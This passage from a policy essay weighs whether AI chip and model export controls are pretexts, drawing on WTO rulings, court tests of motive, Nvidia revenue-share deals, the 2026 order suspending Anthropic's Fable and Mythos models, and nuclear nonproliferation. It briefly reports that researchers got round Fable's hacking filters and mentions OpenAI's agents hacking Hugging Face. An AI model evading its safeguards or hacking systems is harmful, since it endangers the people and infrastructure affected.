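Three days after the steel rulings, China began a WTO dispute over the American chip controls, claiming that they broke rules against discrimination and export restrictions, among others (Office of the US Trade Representative, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*). A spokesman for the trade representative's office replied that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security (TechNode, *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions*, 2022). In a letter of February 2023, the American ambassador to the WTO let Taiwan join the consultations but insisted that security issues were "not susceptible to review" (Pagán, 2023).

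The dispute seems to have stopped there. In early 2026, the American case page still listed it as pending, with no panel established and no action after February 2023. So no WTO panel has decided whether the safety or security justification for the controls is a pretext.

A Chinese victory might change little anyway. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for years, and has done so at least 100 times (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). A government that loses can therefore appeal to a body that can't hear the case, which leaves the ruling without legal force. The United States did this with the clean-energy ruling, as Naidu (2026) describes in *Into the Void*.

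In March 2026 the United States asked WTO members, in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), to agree on a binding interpretation of the security exceptions. Under the proposal, as quoted in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), each government would judge for itself whether an exception applied, and a panel would only "note the invocation". The proposal calls litigation over security "futile" because no government would withdraw a measure it thought necessary for its security.

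The Biden administration had proposed a similar interpretation in December 2024, but it also emphasised that an injured country could bring a "non-violation" claim. Such a claim lets a country seek compensation for lost trade without proving that anyone broke a rule. A could then keep its ban, and B could be compensated without a panel having to decide A's motive. This would be a sensible compromise if governments paid the compensation. The March 2026 proposal, as quoted, doesn't mention such claims.

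China accuses the United States of using national security as a pretext. In November 2026, after a new American rule required licences to export advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil and two other countries, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that Washington had "repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security" (Xinhua, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026). But in the Russian case, China was among the countries that wanted governments to have wide discretion to define their essential security interests. The United States has moved towards favouring such discretion since 1947, when its delegate warned against making the security exception too broad.

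### The main purpose of a detention

The European Court of Human Rights applies a stricter test under Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids governments from restricting rights for any purpose the Convention does not allow. The Court explained how it treats mixed purposes in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017).

Ivane Merabishvili, a former prime minister of Georgia, was an opposition leader when the new government had him arrested in 2013. The Court found reasonable grounds for the arrest. It accepted that the prosecution had a political background, but did not find that its main purpose was to remove him from politics. Seven months later, officials secretly took him from his cell at night to see the chief prosecutor, who wanted information about a former president's bank accounts and an earlier prime minister's death. By then the original reasons for holding him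 had weakened. The Court decided by nine votes to eight that getting this information had become the main purpose of his detention, so Georgia had violated Article 18.

Under this test, an improper purpose leads to a violation only if it predominates. Neither side bears a fixed burden of proof, and the judges may draw inferences from circumstantial evidence. They also consider how reprehensible the improper purpose is, which would help a government whose only improper purpose was to sell more chips.

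The Court accepted that a restriction's main purpose can change over time, so a chip ban could also fail the same test if a later government kept it for profit.

### The census question and the travel ban

American courts test for pretext in several ways. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court compared an official's stated reason with the government's own records. Commerce secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court held that the law allowed him to ask the question and that the evidence could support his choice. But the records showed that he had wanted the question from the start of his tenure, and that his staff had then looked for a department that would request it. The Court found, five to four, that the stated reason was contrived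 and sent the decision back to him.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges may not overturn a policy just because politics or unstated motives influenced it. They also normally rely on the records an agency provides, unless the challengers make a strong showing of bad faith. Ross lost because the only reason he gave didn't match what he had done.

A year earlier, in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court had upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. As a candidate, Donald Trump had called for a complete shutdown of Muslim immigration. The majority considered his statements but asked only whether the policy could reasonably be seen as resulting from a legitimate reason. It decided that the policy could, because security agencies had reviewed conditions around the world, the order's text was neutral on religion, and the government had dropped some Muslim countries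 from the list. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, writing that a reasonable observer would conclude that hostility to Muslims had driven the policy.

American courts apply a but-for test in many cases of alleged racial discrimination. Under *Arlington Heights* (1977), challengers must first show that a discriminatory purpose was one factor in the government's decision. Judges may look for evidence of that purpose in the decision's effects, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure and what officials said at the time. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have made the same decision without that purpose. The case concerned a Chicago suburb that had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The suburb won because the challengers never proved a discriminatory purpose.

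### Which bans would fail?

| Test | A measure fails if | Who must prove it | Leading case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT Article XX | The government did not design it for the permitted purpose, or it disguises a trade barrier | The government | United States lost (2026) |
| GATT Article XXI | There is no emergency or other listed circumstance, or the link to security is implausible | The government, but with little evidence | Russia won (2019) |
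| European Convention, Article 18 | The improper purpose was the main one | No fixed burden | Georgia lost (2017) |
| American but-for test | A forbidden purpose made the difference | The challenger, then the government | Arlington Heights won (1977) |
| Contrived reason | The stated reason was not a real one | The challenger | Commerce Department lost (2019) |
| Deferential review | No legitimate reason could plausibly explain it | The challenger | Trump administration won (2018) |

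These tests give very different results for the four cabinets that banned chip sales for different mixtures of safety and profit. The danger was real in every case, so all four bans would probably survive deferential review. The last two cabinets fail a main-purpose test like the European one, and their bans would also be at risk under the census ruling if they had given the pandemic as their only reason. None of the four would fail the American but-for test, because helping domestic companies, unlike racial discrimination, isn't a forbidden purpose.

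Even the most cynical cabinet's ban would probably pass a test of design and structure if it closely fitted the danger. A sincere cabinet that had let companies write the exemptions would be more likely to fail. Anti-intentionalists should welcome both results.

### Should AI controls get the benefit of the doubt?

Judges have good reasons to defer to governments on security. Much of the evidence is secret, and judges know less about weapons than the officials whose decisions they review. A mistake can also do far more harm than in an ordinary trade dispute. B's companies lose money if a panel wrongly upholds A's ban, but millions of people may die if it wrongly removes the ban.

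The first two reasons apply much better to forecasts about AI than to the terms of a ban. A panel of trade lawyers can't easily judge whether a laboratory in B is six months from a dangerous model, and A may be unable to describe its evidence without exposing a spy. But nobody needs secret intelligence to see that a rule exempts A's allies without checking their security, or lets B buy whatever A's companies don't want. Export controls also last for years, which gives a government time to prepare a fuller explanation than it could in an emergency.

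It would therefore make sense for judges to defer to governments on whether the danger exists but look closely at whether the rule fits it. The Russian case already supports this approach, since it requires governments to give more detail the further their emergency is from armed conflict.

However, under current trade law, a government with a genuine safety reason for a ban might do better to present it as a military measure. If A says that its ban keeps chips from B's army, it can appeal to Article XXI's clause on military supplies. A fear that amateurs will make a virus fits Article XXI less easily, because it has nothing to do with an army and may not count as an emergency in international relations. The natural defence would be the health exception in Article XX, which would require A to show that no milder measure would work and that it was not discriminating unjustifiably. Galbraith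 and Wu expect the clean-energy ruling to push governments towards the security exception for much the same reason.

American courts offer little help to companies that suspect the stated reason for an export control is a pretext. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review. A chipmaker therefore couldn't bring the kind of claim that kept a citizenship question off the 2020 census, though it could still argue that a control was unconstitutional.

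### Passing the same measure again

If a court strikes down A's ban because the cabinet wanted the market, the cabinet could pass the same ban the next day and talk only about the pandemic. The Supreme Court raised this objection in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), when it refused to strike down a law against burning draft cards. The Court said Congress could pass the same law again after a legislator made a "wiser" speech about it.

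The same objection helped decide *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). Jackson, Mississippi, had closed its public swimming pools after courts ordered it to desegregate them. The Supreme Court upheld the closure by five votes to four, partly because the city could have closed the pools again for different reasons if the Court had struck the closure down.

Governments don't always try again after losing. The Trump administration abandoned the citizenship question within weeks because it needed to print the census forms. Governments that do try again often change the rule. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles. It accepted the conservation purpose but objected that the United States had negotiated seriously with only some countries and had required exporting countries to use practically the same methods as its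 own. The United States then accepted comparable methods and tried to negotiate more widely, and in 2001 it won, with the ban still in place.

*Hunter v. Underwood* (1985) is a closer test of the objection because the Court struck down a law for its motive. Alabama's 1901 constitution took the vote from people convicted of certain crimes, and its drafters openly wanted to keep Black citizens from voting. The state adopted a new version in 1996, which fits the objection, but it covered only felonies, while the old one also covered minor offences such as passing bad cheques.

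Courts that examine motives may also teach officials to hide them. A commerce secretary who has read the census ruling will be more careful about what goes into an email. This is a good reason to give a rule's terms, which are harder to hide, more weight than what officials said about it.

The objection is strongest when a measure is both sound and urgent. If judges lift A's ban and the cabinet needs three months to pass it again, the laboratories have three months to buy chips. But judges can reject a pretext without removing the protection. American courts sometimes send a faulty rule back to an agency and leave the rule in force in the meantime. A court could do the same with a chip ban and give the cabinet, say, 90 days to justify each part on safety grounds or drop it.

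## Reading motive from the record of AI controls

A court has to uphold a measure or strike it down, but an ally deciding how far to trust country A can lower its confidence in A's claims somewhat when it suspects a pretext.

A false or partial reason from A should make the ally less confident that the danger is as bad as A says, that the rule fits the danger, and that A will use its control over chips decently in future. The last is a prediction, and even Scanlon thinks intentions are useful for making predictions. The ally need not lose confidence in all three equally. If the ally's own scientists have seen inside B's laboratories, A's dishonesty barely affects the ally's view of the danger, but the ally can still worry about what A will do next year.

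### The arithmetic of suspicion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The claim here is that safety concerns determine what a control covers and when it ends. Suppose an observer gives this claim even odds, then learns that state A sells exemptions but has also imposed a restriction that burdens A itself heavily. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

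| Evidence | Probability if safety governs | Probability if it doesn't | Odds that safety governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 to 1 |
| A sells exemptions | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 to 3 |
| A imposes a restriction costly to itself | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 to 3 |

Selling exemptions is three times as likely if safety doesn't govern, so the observer's confidence that it does falls from 50 percent to 25. The costly restriction is five times as likely if safety does govern, so that confidence then rises to about 63 percent.

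Multiplying like this assumes that the two facts are independent once we settle whether safety governs, and they may not be. Nobody will pay for an exemption from a ban that doesn't hurt them, so a cynical government might impose an expensive ban because it plans to sell exemptions. Among cynical governments that sell exemptions, the probability of a costly restriction might then be 0.4 instead of 0.1. With that one change, the final odds are 5 to 12, or 29 percent, and the costly restriction is very little evidence in A's favor.

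It also matters who a ban hurts, because one that ruins a company the president dislikes may damage the country's economy but do the president little harm.

### Chips for a share of the revenue

Nvidia designed its H20 chip so that it could keep selling to China after Washington tightened the limits in October 2023. The Trump administration halted sales in April 2025, citing national security, and reversed the decision in July. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the Chinese sales. According to Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), he had wanted 20 percent, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang bargained him down. Trump called the chip "obsolete". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had already linked the renewed sales to a trade agreement on rare earth magnets, which China dominates.

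The H200 is a much more powerful chip, and Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China for a 25 percent cut. The terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For the H200 and similar chips, the Bureau replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided that the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

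- shipments of the chip to China and Macau will be at most half of those to customers in the United States;
- no American customer will wait longer because of the sale;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips in the United States before export.

That list omits the fee because the Export Control Reform Act forbids the Bureau to charge for considering a licence application. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, explains that the government collects it through an import duty instead. The testing requirement brings Nvidia's chips from Taiwan into the United States, where they incur a 25 percent duty. A White House proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, and Dong finds that the other exemptions cover virtually every domestic use, so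 the duty falls on chips bound for China. Dong argues that this is an illegal fee and a tax that Congress never authorised.

The testing has a security purpose, since it lets officials check that a chip is no more powerful than its licence allows. A trustworthy laboratory in Taiwan could check the same thing, but the government may have more confidence in domestic laboratories. Requiring domestic testing also means that the chips must be imported, which allows the government to tax them.

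Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200 family in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. The company then stopped shipping them without explaining why. A 25 percent duty on $2.4 billion is about $600 million, which is less than the federal government spends in an hour, so revenue was probably not the main motive. Officials probably cared more about a trade deal with Beijing or about Nvidia's position in the Chinese market.

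### Is a danger for sale still a danger?

Geoff Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, objected to the H20 deal by asking why the government would allow the sales at all if they threaten national security, and why it would penalise them if they don't (quoted in Jackson, 2025, *NVIDIA, AMD to Hand Over 15% of China AI Revenue*).

A government can consider a danger serious enough to discourage but small enough to tolerate at a price, which is why governments tax petrol and cigarettes. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, complained that risking security for revenue is like cutting the defence budget. His comparison slightly supports the administration's case, because governments cut defence budgets without believing that their enemies have gone away.

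That answer works only for moderate dangers, since no share of Nvidia's revenue would compensate for a pandemic. A fee meant to discourage risky sales would also be higher for a cloud company with military customers than for a hospital, but this one was the same for both. So the deals are strong evidence that the officials who made them didn't think these chips could lead to catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that they saw no military risk.

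A more charitable reading is that officials had reassessed the risk. Lutnick described the H20 as only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said when the H200 rule came out that export controls should "evolve with changes in technology". Nvidia had faster chips by then, and Brookings pointed out that Chinese developers had built capable models entirely on Chinese chips. An official in January 2026 could also have sincerely shared its mistaken view that AI progress had stalled. The rule's conditions are also some evidence for this reading, since a government that had never believed in any danger would have had little reason to ask who would use the chips.

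But a reassessment doesn't explain the payment. Dong quotes Trump as saying of the H20 deal that if he allowed the sales, he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something". The rule's explanatory section contains no new estimate of the risk and is instead about preserving American leadership in AI. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. This is only weak evidence that the case-by-case review was a formality, since officials sometimes hurry through work they believe in.

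The details of the rule are more informative than these remarks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* estimates that the volume cap would let in about a million H200s. That is enough for the largest AI data centre in the world, and 2.5 times as much computing power as China would otherwise have added in 2026 from its own chips. The customer checks depend on buyers such as Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, and the Commerce Department has few ways of proving that a certificate is false. A cap of this size might keep the United States ahead in total computing power, but it would do almost nothing to stop a laboratory in China from building a model that could help an amateur make a virus. The promise that Americans won't have to wait comes from the GAIN AI Act, the 2025 bill to put domestic buyers first, and is even less relevant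 to that risk.

Most likely, some officials really thought the older chips had become less dangerous, which would explain why the threshold rose, while others saw something to bargain with, which would explain the price. CSIS's *Export Controls* describes a similar shift over a longer period, in which controls that addressed narrow security concerns in 2022 came to be used for revenue, industrial policy and trade negotiations as well.

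An observer who started at even odds could reasonably move towards 1 to 3 after the H20 deal. Moving again to 1 to 9 after the H200 deal would be a mistake, because the same president was extending the same idea to a better chip, which made the second sale much less surprising than the first. The deals are also very weak evidence of why Biden's officials imposed the original controls.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

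On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent it a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), no government had previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

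Mythos and Fable use the same underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fable was for general use, with filters to block dangerous hacking requests. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around the filters, and their report reached the government.

The two sides agree on that much. Rozenshtein relays the government's version from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the order was a reluctant last resort against the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials may also have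 worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report of this from a single source, but Anthropic says that officials never raised it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details and that the government offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that several weaker models found the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The company then trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time.

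Anthropic is a party to the dispute and had a great deal of money at stake. It was preparing to sell shares to the public after investors valued it at $965 billion, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It also ran the comparison with other models itself. But outsiders can check a claim about what publicly available models can do, unlike a claim about secret intelligence. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also says the technique works on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

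The government's best argument applies even if this particular flaw was minor. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the filters kept the public from using those abilities. An official who learns of a small hole in the filters three days after release may reasonably fear a bigger one, and Hoefer points out that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.

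The legal basis was weaker. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but covered foreigners from everywhere. It also questions whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, because the user sends a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights or the code. The Bureau had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to close that gap for foreign remote access. Rozenshtein, however, finds the legal authority plausible, at least for the weights and perhaps for dangerous answers.

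### Safety, profit or punishment?

The order would have been a strange way to pursue commercial advantage, because it shut down an American company's best product and cut off paying customers worldwide. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes how it also affected close allies, some of which were relying on Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Under the arithmetic above, a restriction that does so much harm to the interests of the state imposing it should count heavily as evidence of a safety motive.

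That reasoning holds only if profit is the only possible motive besides safety, but the company's defenders alleged another, political retaliation. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When the June order was issued, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated it as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. The digital rights group EFF called the Pentagon's sanctions clear retaliation and the June order another step in a war on Anthropic.

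Suppose, again for illustration, that the probability of such an order is 0.5 if officials are motivated by safety, 0.1 if they want commercial advantage, and 0.5 if they want to punish the company. The order then favors safety over commercial advantage by five to one, but it doesn't help distinguish safety from punishment. An observer who considered only safety and commercial advantage would be far too confident that safety was the motive.

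The government's treatment of other companies is better evidence. Hoefer distinguishes two standards for controlling a model. Under the first, officials ask whether the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under the second, they control any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. If Anthropic's tests are right, the reported technique doesn't justify control under the first standard, because weaker models could do the same work. The second standard would justify an order against Anthropic's models, but also one against GPT-5.5, which Rozenshtein says the government reportedly had no plans to issue. The only safety reason for singling out Anthropic's models is the broader fear that someone would soon gain access to the full abilities of Mythos. Even that reason was short-lived. *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026), on the security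 expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, takes the danger seriously but puts the other leading models no more than a few months behind.

Other facts count against retaliation. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to want it punished. Anthropic's relations with the government had also been improving. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by the end of June the government had also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, although this was only a request and came after critics had complained about unequal treatment. The terms for lifting the order are perhaps the strongest evidence. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious activity. An official worried about hacking would ask for these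 terms, while one retaliating over autonomous weapons would presumably have asked for something about those weapons.

The poor fit between the order and the danger is harder to interpret. Barring every foreigner, including researchers who might have helped to repair the filters, is excessive if the worry is Chinese intelligence. Officials may have been indifferent to Anthropic's losses, or they may have written the order in a hurry, using a legal tool designed for chip shipments. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling" because the same administration was loosening chip controls on China while it locked allies out of a model. An administration with a consistent fear of China would probably not have adopted both policies, though a defender could say that controlling an ageing chip is less urgent than controlling a working hacking tool.

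Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, said in Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026) that even if the flaw was a legitimate security concern, the order "still smacks of an ongoing vendetta". Officials were probably genuinely worried about the flaw, and probably acted faster because the company was Anthropic.

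### What a bad motive can't show

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. People commit it when they say that Mythos must be harmless because Hegseth hates Anthropic, or that AI can't be dangerous because Anthropic profits from saying it is.

James Lewis, writing for CEPA, keeps his doubts about motive separate from his case against the warnings. He suspects that some of the alarm about AI comes from companies that use grave warnings as publicity. But he argues that the warnings are wrong whether or not the companies believe them, based on what other countries and other tools can already do. His claim that AI has produced no real-world examples of the threat is hard to reconcile with the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Still, readers can settle that dispute by looking at the evidence, without deciding whether anyone at Anthropic is sincere.

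An ally that distrusts state A's motives may have reason to ignore its warning about rival state B, but not to treat the warning as evidence that B is safe. Suppose the ally thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B's laboratories are dangerous, and then A issues a warning. If A is motivated by safety, it would give the warning with probability 0.9 if the laboratories were dangerous and 0.1 if they weren't, so the ally should raise its estimate to about 69 percent. If A only wants the market, it would give the warning with probability 0.9 in either case, so the ally's estimate should stay at 20 percent.

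A warning from a government that cares about safety raises the ally's estimate of the probability of danger from 20 percent to 69. A warning from one that wants only the market leaves it at 20. If the ally initially saw a 25 percent chance that safety was the motive, the warning raises its estimate to 24 percent. A bad motive can therefore make A's warning uninformative, but it can't lower the ally's estimate below the original 20 percent. For that, the ally needs evidence about the laboratories.

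A's conduct can sometimes be evidence of whether the danger is real. If A has secret intelligence about the laboratories and sells them chips anyway, perhaps it knows that they are harmless. This is the sound part of the argument that if A sells the chips, there is no danger. But the inference depends on A caring whether the danger is real. If a government is greedy enough to sell to a dangerous laboratory, its sales are no evidence of whether the laboratory is dangerous. Critics therefore can't easily argue both that the administration cares only about money and that its chip sales prove the chips are safe. Even greedy officials have some reason to care about a pandemic, because it would kill them too, so their sales are some evidence about that risk. The sales are much weaker evidence about a missile programme aimed at somebody else.

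Distrust of how a government will use its power is different, because it can be justified even when the danger is real. Even if the Amazon report had been as alarming as Sacks said, an ally that used Mythos to protect its power grid would still have learned that Washington could cut off its access within hours with an unpublished letter. When Lutnick lifted the order, he reserved the right to impose it again.

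## Double standards in the nuclear nonproliferation regime

When Washington eased its order in June, American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos before any foreigner did. A government that keeps a dangerous technology while denying it to others invites the accusation of a double standard, which means holding others to a rule it does not apply to itself, without a relevant difference between the cases. Governments have argued about this accusation over nuclear weapons for more than half a century.

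### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, divides its members into two classes. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting civilian material to make them.

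In return, Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI obliges every member, armed or not, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, and people still disagree about what it requires. The International Court of Justice declared unanimously in 1996 that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion. *Minimum Deterrence Nonproliferation and Arms Reductions*, a study released by the US Defense Department, disputes that Article VI obliges the five to eliminate their weapons.

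The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s (Bass 2020, *Just and Unjust Proliferation*), but nine have them today.

### "Nuclear apartheid"

India exploded five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an article in *Foreign Affairs* (Singh, 1998). He asked why India's weapons would be dangerous if those of the five recognized nuclear powers made those countries safer. Western countries kept their weapons because they believed that deterrence worked, and Singh saw no reason why it would fail in India. He also pointed out that American nuclear weapons protected allies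 in Europe and Asia that had none of their own, which left mainly Africa and southern Asia unprotected. The armed states, he wrote, "preach to the have-nots to have even less." He rejected this double standard and would accept either universal disarmament or equal security for everyone.

This argument is a powerful complaint about the five recognised nuclear powers but a weaker defence of India's tests. A consistent rule could allow everyone the bomb or no one, so Singh also needed deterrence to work. If it works for India, it should work for Pakistan too, which tested its own weapons within weeks. Yet Singh treated China's help for Pakistan's programme as a grave threat to India. Bass lists consistency among six recurring arguments for new arsenals. He finds most of them badly flawed and considers self-defence and extreme emergency the best. He adds that much of the case against new arsenals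 also implies that the existing nuclear powers should move towards disarmament.

Singh denied that the tests were a bid for votes. He argued that a government that wanted only applause could have set off one simple device, whereas India had tested a range of designs. His inference is fair, but a government can want both votes and a working deterrent. A critic in Himal Southasian replied that the threat to India had fallen and that the talk of fighting nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the real reason for the tests. Even if the critic was right, the nonproliferation treaty could still be unfair.

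### Exporters, India and Israel

India had first tested a device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus what its members may sell and on what terms. In 1992 the group decided to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, except for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Its members also restrict technology for enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Many developing countries regard these restrictions as a breach of Article IV, because they had already renounced weapons and the sellers then added conditions that most buyers had no vote on.

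In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its inspection rule. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors, but not its weapons or military facilities. It had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it could now buy the civilian nuclear technology that the treaty had offered to countries that gave up the bomb. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. The two cases differed in a relevant way, since Pakistan's best-known nuclear scientist had sold bomb technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the group exempted India by name. If it had instead set criteria that any country could meet, the exemption would have looked much less like a favour to a useful partner.

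Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though almost everyone believes it does. In an article carried by Common Dreams (2013), the South African archbishop Desmond Tutu asked, "What standing has Israel to urge Iran not to acquire the bomb?" Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it has not broken it. Arab governments mainly blame the United States, which urges them to respect the treaty while protecting a neighbour that stays outside it. When members agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty, they also called for a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East, which still does not exist.

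The oldest grievance is about disarmament. The world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but the nuclear-armed states are modernising what remains. In 2017, 122 countries, none of which had nuclear weapons, endorsed a treaty banning them.

### Can the inequality be justified?

Defenders of the double standard usually argue that everyone is safer with fewer nuclear-armed states. Each new arsenal adds another chance of accident, theft or miscalculation, and the danger extends far beyond the country that builds it. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who ran nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, thinks this gives a strong moral case for stopping the spread, despite Iran's and North Korea's appeals to sovereignty. Nye (2005) also insists that the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds the armed states, but does not think it requires them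 to disarm quickly where that would make war more likely. Writing about Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil and was later invaded by Russia, Nye (2022) still maintained that all countries gain more from a strong nonproliferation regime than from arsenals of their own.

Nye does not give the armed states a blank cheque. Craig and Ruzicka (2013), in *The Nonproliferation Complex*, describe four conditions that he set in 1986 for the inequality to be morally acceptable:

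- The weapons must serve only for self-defence.
- Their owners must take special care to reduce the risk of using them.
- The arrangement must preserve the independence of other states.
- The owners must take steps to rely on the weapons less.

These conditions are sensible because they require the privileged states to do something in return for their privilege. They also show why the treaty's cutoff date alone is a poor justification, since having exploded a bomb by the end of 1966 does not make a country more careful with it.

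Defenders also point out that nearly every country agreed to the treaty. Many small countries wanted it for their own protection, since a promise not to build a bomb is worth making if the neighbours make it too. But the agreement was not entirely voluntary. Bell (2023) lists American military, economic and civilian nuclear power among the main reasons nonproliferation has worked, since it let Washington change what other governments stood to gain or lose. South Korea, for example, ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure. The argument from consent also doesn't answer India's objection, because India never agreed to the treaty.

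The inequality was also supposed to be temporary. The treaty's first term ran for 25 years, and the members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. They could have renewed it for a fixed period and made further renewals depend on progress towards disarmament. Instead they extended it indefinitely, without a vote. Singh complained that this permanently legitimised the existing arsenals. Craig and Ruzicka think it gave up the unarmed countries' best chance to hold the five to their side of the bargain. A permanent treaty does not make the arsenals permanent, but it did make it much easier for their owners to delay disarmament.

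### "Who are you to blame me?"

Philosophers have written a lot about Tutu's question of standing. In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, Fritz and Miller imagine that Jeff and Kate both cheat on a law school entrance test. Jeff reproaches Kate, who calls him a hypocrite and asks who he is to blame her. Fritz and Miller agree with Kate that Jeff lacks standing, which they understand as a right to blame, but Kate is still blameworthy for cheating.

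Jeff is a hypocrite because he is disposed to blame others for cheating but not himself, and has no good reason for the difference. He could share her fault and still reproach her if he felt remorse and blamed himself just as readily. Fritz and Miller argue that his unequal disposition to blame amounts to rejecting the moral equality of persons. Since that equality gives everyone the right to blame, Jeff forfeits the right.

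The last step is doubtful, since a thief who rejects the whole idea of property still owns his coat. But the conclusion may not need that step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view developed by Ori Herstein, on which a hypocrite's demand is valid but the other person may set it aside without considering its merits. It also describes philosophers who think it unwise to dismiss hypocritical critics at all, because asking "who are you?" is often just a way to avoid the criticism.

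On any of these views, Jeff's hypocrisy does not show that cheating is acceptable. Suppose that state A bans chip sales to state B to prevent a pandemic, while A's own laboratories build the same kind of model as B's with no better safeguards. If A demands that B close its laboratories, B may reasonably reply that A should close its own first. But B needs a different answer if state C, which has no such laboratories, makes the same demand, because the virus would be just as deadly whoever complained about it.

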